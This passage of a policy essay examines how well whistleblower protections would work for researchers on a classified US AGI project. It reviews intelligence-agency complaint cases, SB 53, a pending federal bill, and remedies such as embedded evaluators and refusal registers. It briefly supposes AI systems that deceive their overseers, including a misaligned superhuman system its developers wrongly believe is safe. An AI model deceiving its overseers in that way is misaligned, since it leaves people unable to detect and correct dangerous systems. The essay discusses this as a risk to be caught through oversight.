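That text names intelligence agencies in its definition of who is protected, and it appears to remove the current exception for intelligence work. The House passed its own version in July, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (2026). But FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reports that the House version left out intelligence contractors.

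The House debated the Senate's bill on 30 November but postponed the vote after a member objected that too few people were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). The schedule in Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026) lists the bill "as amended", so the final text may not keep the intelligence coverage, which is probably the most important detail in the bill for a cleared AGI project.

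### How the channels have worked

The public record of complaints isn't encouraging, but it is thin because most complaints are secret, and it overrepresents cases that went badly enough to become news.

The Daily Beast reported in 2018 on an unpublished review of 190 complaints of retaliation at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had sided with the employee in only one case, which took 742 days. Some of the other 189 complaints were surely unfounded, since anyone facing dismissal has a reason to claim retaliation. Even so, a researcher who knew these results would be unwise to rely on the protection against retaliation.

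In 2002 several former officials of the National Security Agency (NSA) and a congressional staffer complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about a wasteful surveillance programme called Trailblazer. Thomas Drake, who still worked at the NSA, supplied information. The inspector general largely agreed with them, but the FBI later raided their homes while looking for the source of a newspaper leak. The government charged Drake under the Espionage Act in 2010, but its case collapsed the next year and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Drake had also spoken to a reporter, but nobody has shown that the others who were raided went outside official channels.

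An inspector general can also retaliate against staff who raise an alarm. In 2016 a panel of other inspectors general found that George Ellard, who held the post at the NSA, had retaliated against a whistleblower. Ellard had earlier said that Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked the agency's secrets in 2013, could have come to him. The finding at least shows that the review panel could rule against a powerful official.

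#### Two complaints that got stuck

In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent within the 14 days the law allows. The acting director of national intelligence didn't forward it to Congress within the required seven days. Justice Department lawyers had advised that it wasn't an urgent concern because the call wasn't an intelligence activity under the director's authority.

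Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, and they received it in late September after a public row. The channel eventually worked, mainly because Atkinson, the inspector general, was willing to tell Congress that it had not been given the complaint. Trump dismissed him the following April.

The second case took much longer. In May 2025 someone filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. The Wall Street Journal reported that the complaint was so highly classified that officials spent months disputing how to share it. A few congressional leaders saw it in February 2026, about eight months after the 21-day timetable would have run out. The inspector general's office said the specific allegations against Gabbard weren't credible, so the delay may not have hidden any wrongdoing. But a warning about a training run would have been useless after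 such a delay, even if it was correct.

#### The dismissed inspectors general

On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those of the Pentagon and the Energy Department, the departments most likely to oversee a project outside the intelligence agencies. He didn't give Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, partly because Trump could then give notice and dismiss them again.

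The effect this had on reporting is hard to measure, because nobody can count the people who decided to stay quiet. Some posts took a long time to fill. Bureaucracy Times lists nominees for inspector general at the Interior and Education departments among those a Senate committee was due to consider on 1 December 2026, nearly two years after both departments lost theirs. An acting official can do the job well, but one who hopes for the permanent post has a reason to avoid angering the president.

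The most important effect may be on the hardest complaints. An inspector general can still safely investigate a contractor who overcharges for chips, but investigating an AGI project that the president personally wanted to finish would be much riskier.

Federal staff might also face more secrecy agreements. Wagner (2026) reported in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that the administration was considering greatly expanding agencies' use of them. Virginia Democrats had proposed the bill in the title, but it hadn't become law when he wrote.

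### Are uncleared lab staff better protected?

AI company staff outside classified projects are freer to talk, but their legal protection has gaps too. Before 2026, most had only the protection of ordinary whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct. Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign its exit agreement. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law gave people like him little help because the dangers they feared weren't illegal.

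Sayidali and colleagues also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither could a colleague deciding whether to object.

#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

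The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester qualifies, but an engineer who finds the same evidence while fixing a data pipeline might not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

California's SB 53 would help staff very little in a classified project. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, which could rule out a complaint about the project itself. A state law also can't authorise anyone to give classified test results to the state's attorney general.

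#### The federal bill

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025, and it went to the committee that handles labour matters. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, someone will have to introduce it again.

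The bill would cover current and former employees of AI companies and independent contractors. They could tell a regulator, the US attorney general or any member of Congress about a security weakness, a violation of federal law or a substantial danger. A successful claimant could get their job back with double back pay.

The bill covers a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, and that wording is a problem for the researcher whose managers carry on with the run. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the phrase, which is new to federal whistleblowing law, would make the employee prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. A company could claim it had responded appropriately because it ran one more test and held one more meeting.

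Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want several other changes. The bill doesn't protect people who refuse an unlawful order, and it leaves out evaluators who work for an outside organisation. It also doesn't explicitly restore lost equity, which for a senior researcher could be worth far more than double pay.

The bill's reporting channels include people who could receive classified information, such as cleared members of Congress. But a ban on firing someone for a report doesn't permit them to reveal secrets, so secrecy rules would presumably still determine which details they could share. The bill might give a researcher on a classified project a better remedy after being fired, but no additional people to report to.

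| Protection | Who has it | Covers a danger when no law is broken? | Who can put things right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence retaliation law | Intelligence employees and contractors' staff | Yes, if substantial and specific | The executive branch; no court |
| Contractor laws | Contractors' staff outside intelligence | Yes, if substantial and specific | The agency, then a federal court |
| SB 53 | Lab staff who assess or manage critical risks | Yes, if tied to a catastrophic risk | A court |
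| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | AI company employees and independent contractors | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | The Labor Department or a federal court |

### What would make an alarm more likely to work?

Each proposed remedy mainly restores one of the four conditions that give staff leverage: they know what the project is doing, they can find allies, they can bear the consequences of acting, and they are hard to replace.

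#### People who understand the warning

An inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a researcher's claim about deceptive AI is credible. Without technical staff, they would probably have to ask the project's own experts, whose judgement the researcher is questioning. Five or ten cleared specialists in the inspector general's office would largely solve this and would cost almost nothing compared with the project. They would also have access to several compartments, so they might notice that two teams had reported the same problem. But they would be much less useful if the president dismissed the inspector general.

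Cleared experts working for Congress would be harder to remove, since they would be in a different branch of government. Congress closed its technology assessment office in 1995 and would need to rebuild some of that expertise. The experts would also need a legal right to see the project's test results. Without that right, managers could wait for a complaint and then argue about who was cleared to read the complaint.

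Under a pending bill, large AI contractors would themselves have to notify the Pentagon of an acute national security risk within 72 hours, and the defence secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). The committees would therefore hear within ten days, less than half the time a whistleblower's complaint can take. But a company wouldn't report a test result it thought was harmless.

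#### Outsiders inside the project

Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. One answer is to put independent evaluators inside the labs. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators can see a model during development, when a warning is still useful, and they don't depend on the lab for promotion. In a classified project, though, officials could revoke their clearances, and evaluators who couldn't publish could report concerns only to the same few people as everyone else on the project.

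The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, could supply cleared evaluators for the government's secret tests of private models. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't take money from the developers they would assess.

That is a good arrangement while companies build the models. But if the Pentagon both directed the AGI project and sponsored the research centre, the evaluators would depend on the developer. A cleared project would need evaluators who got their budget and clearances from outside the Pentagon, perhaps from Congress or a department with no stake in the project.

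#### A recorded right to refuse

The Senate's contractor bill would protect staff who refuse an order, but only if obeying it would break a rule. A broader right would let researchers refuse a particular task they thought was dangerous, write down why, and keep their job and clearance. Inspectors and the cleared experts in Congress would see every written explanation.

Two US agencies offer precedents for recording technical dissent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets staff file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews, and the Energy Department has a similar process for safety issues. Neither process gives staff a veto, but both make disagreement an expected part of expert work, so a dissenter doesn't have to accuse anyone of misconduct.

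A register of refusals could also help people find allies. In the earlier team of 300, compartments kept the 200 willing people from learning how many they were. Each person could file a sealed statement with the inspector general, who would open it only if 100 others filed the same one. Nobody would have to go first, and the process wouldn't reveal one compartment's work to another. Federal employees would have to file an objection rather than a refusal, since a joint refusal could count as an illegal strike.

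The register would be most useful if an entry could delay the run. For instance, a complaint that the inspector general's specialists thought plausible could pause it for 14 days. Three such complaints a year would add up to a delay of at most 42 days. That is a long time if a rival is two months behind, but a project with a one-year lead could accept it.

#### More than one project

Having several projects would mainly help staff by making it less risky for their careers to speak up or resign. A researcher who resigned or lost an argument could look for work at another cleared project, and that project might have its own reasons to test the researcher's claim. But staff could also become easier to replace, because each project could recruit from the others. Having several projects would also bring back the competition that a single project is supposed to end, so protecting whistleblowers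 seems a weak reason on its own to choose that arrangement.

#### Publishing safety findings

Kokotajlo wants to let far more people see the evidence. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, he predicts that the first AGI will by default stay secret for months while its developers use it to build better systems. A few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether it could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of the first group's concerns to take seriously.

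He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is safe. If the system were aligned, the same small group would have extraordinary power. By his argument, involving the White House might also make things harder for whistleblowers. A president who knew nothing about a company's secret project might be alarmed by a warning and shut the project down. A president who had already approved it would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor.

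Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would make a race worse. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and expects the Chinese government to find out through spying. He notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. If he is right, secrecy would mostly keep information from the American public and outside scientists.

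He doesn't want companies to publish the weights. He suggests that they do the following:

- post their best internal scores once their models pass an agreed level
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally
- publish a "safety case", a document explaining why they think they aren't endangering the public
- let employees criticise the safety case online without approval

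These measures would restore more of the staff's leverage than any of the others. They would let staff know what the project's leaders were claiming, see which colleagues disagreed, and speak without revealing a secret. Outside researchers could also check a warning, so it wouldn't depend on one person's credibility.

Kokotajlo admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and he is more confident in his diagnosis than in these policies. His weakest claim is that China would know anyway. Spies might learn that a system exists without learning how well it performs on each test. It would also be hard to vet 10,000 users. A government that had classified the project to protect its methods would almost certainly reject the full list of policies.

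A classified project could make some information public. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes partial disclosure for the government's unpublished framework for testing models. Specific technical findings would stay secret, but the government would publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how each ended. If officials failed to report, someone would have to notify an inspector general or Congress.

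A classified project could similarly publish the number of formal safety objections staff filed each quarter, the number managers had answered, and the number of runs that started before managers answered. A foreign spy would learn very little from "14 objections, 9 answered, 2 runs started before an answer". Cleared staff would learn that they weren't the only ones worried, and a member of Congress would know what to ask about.
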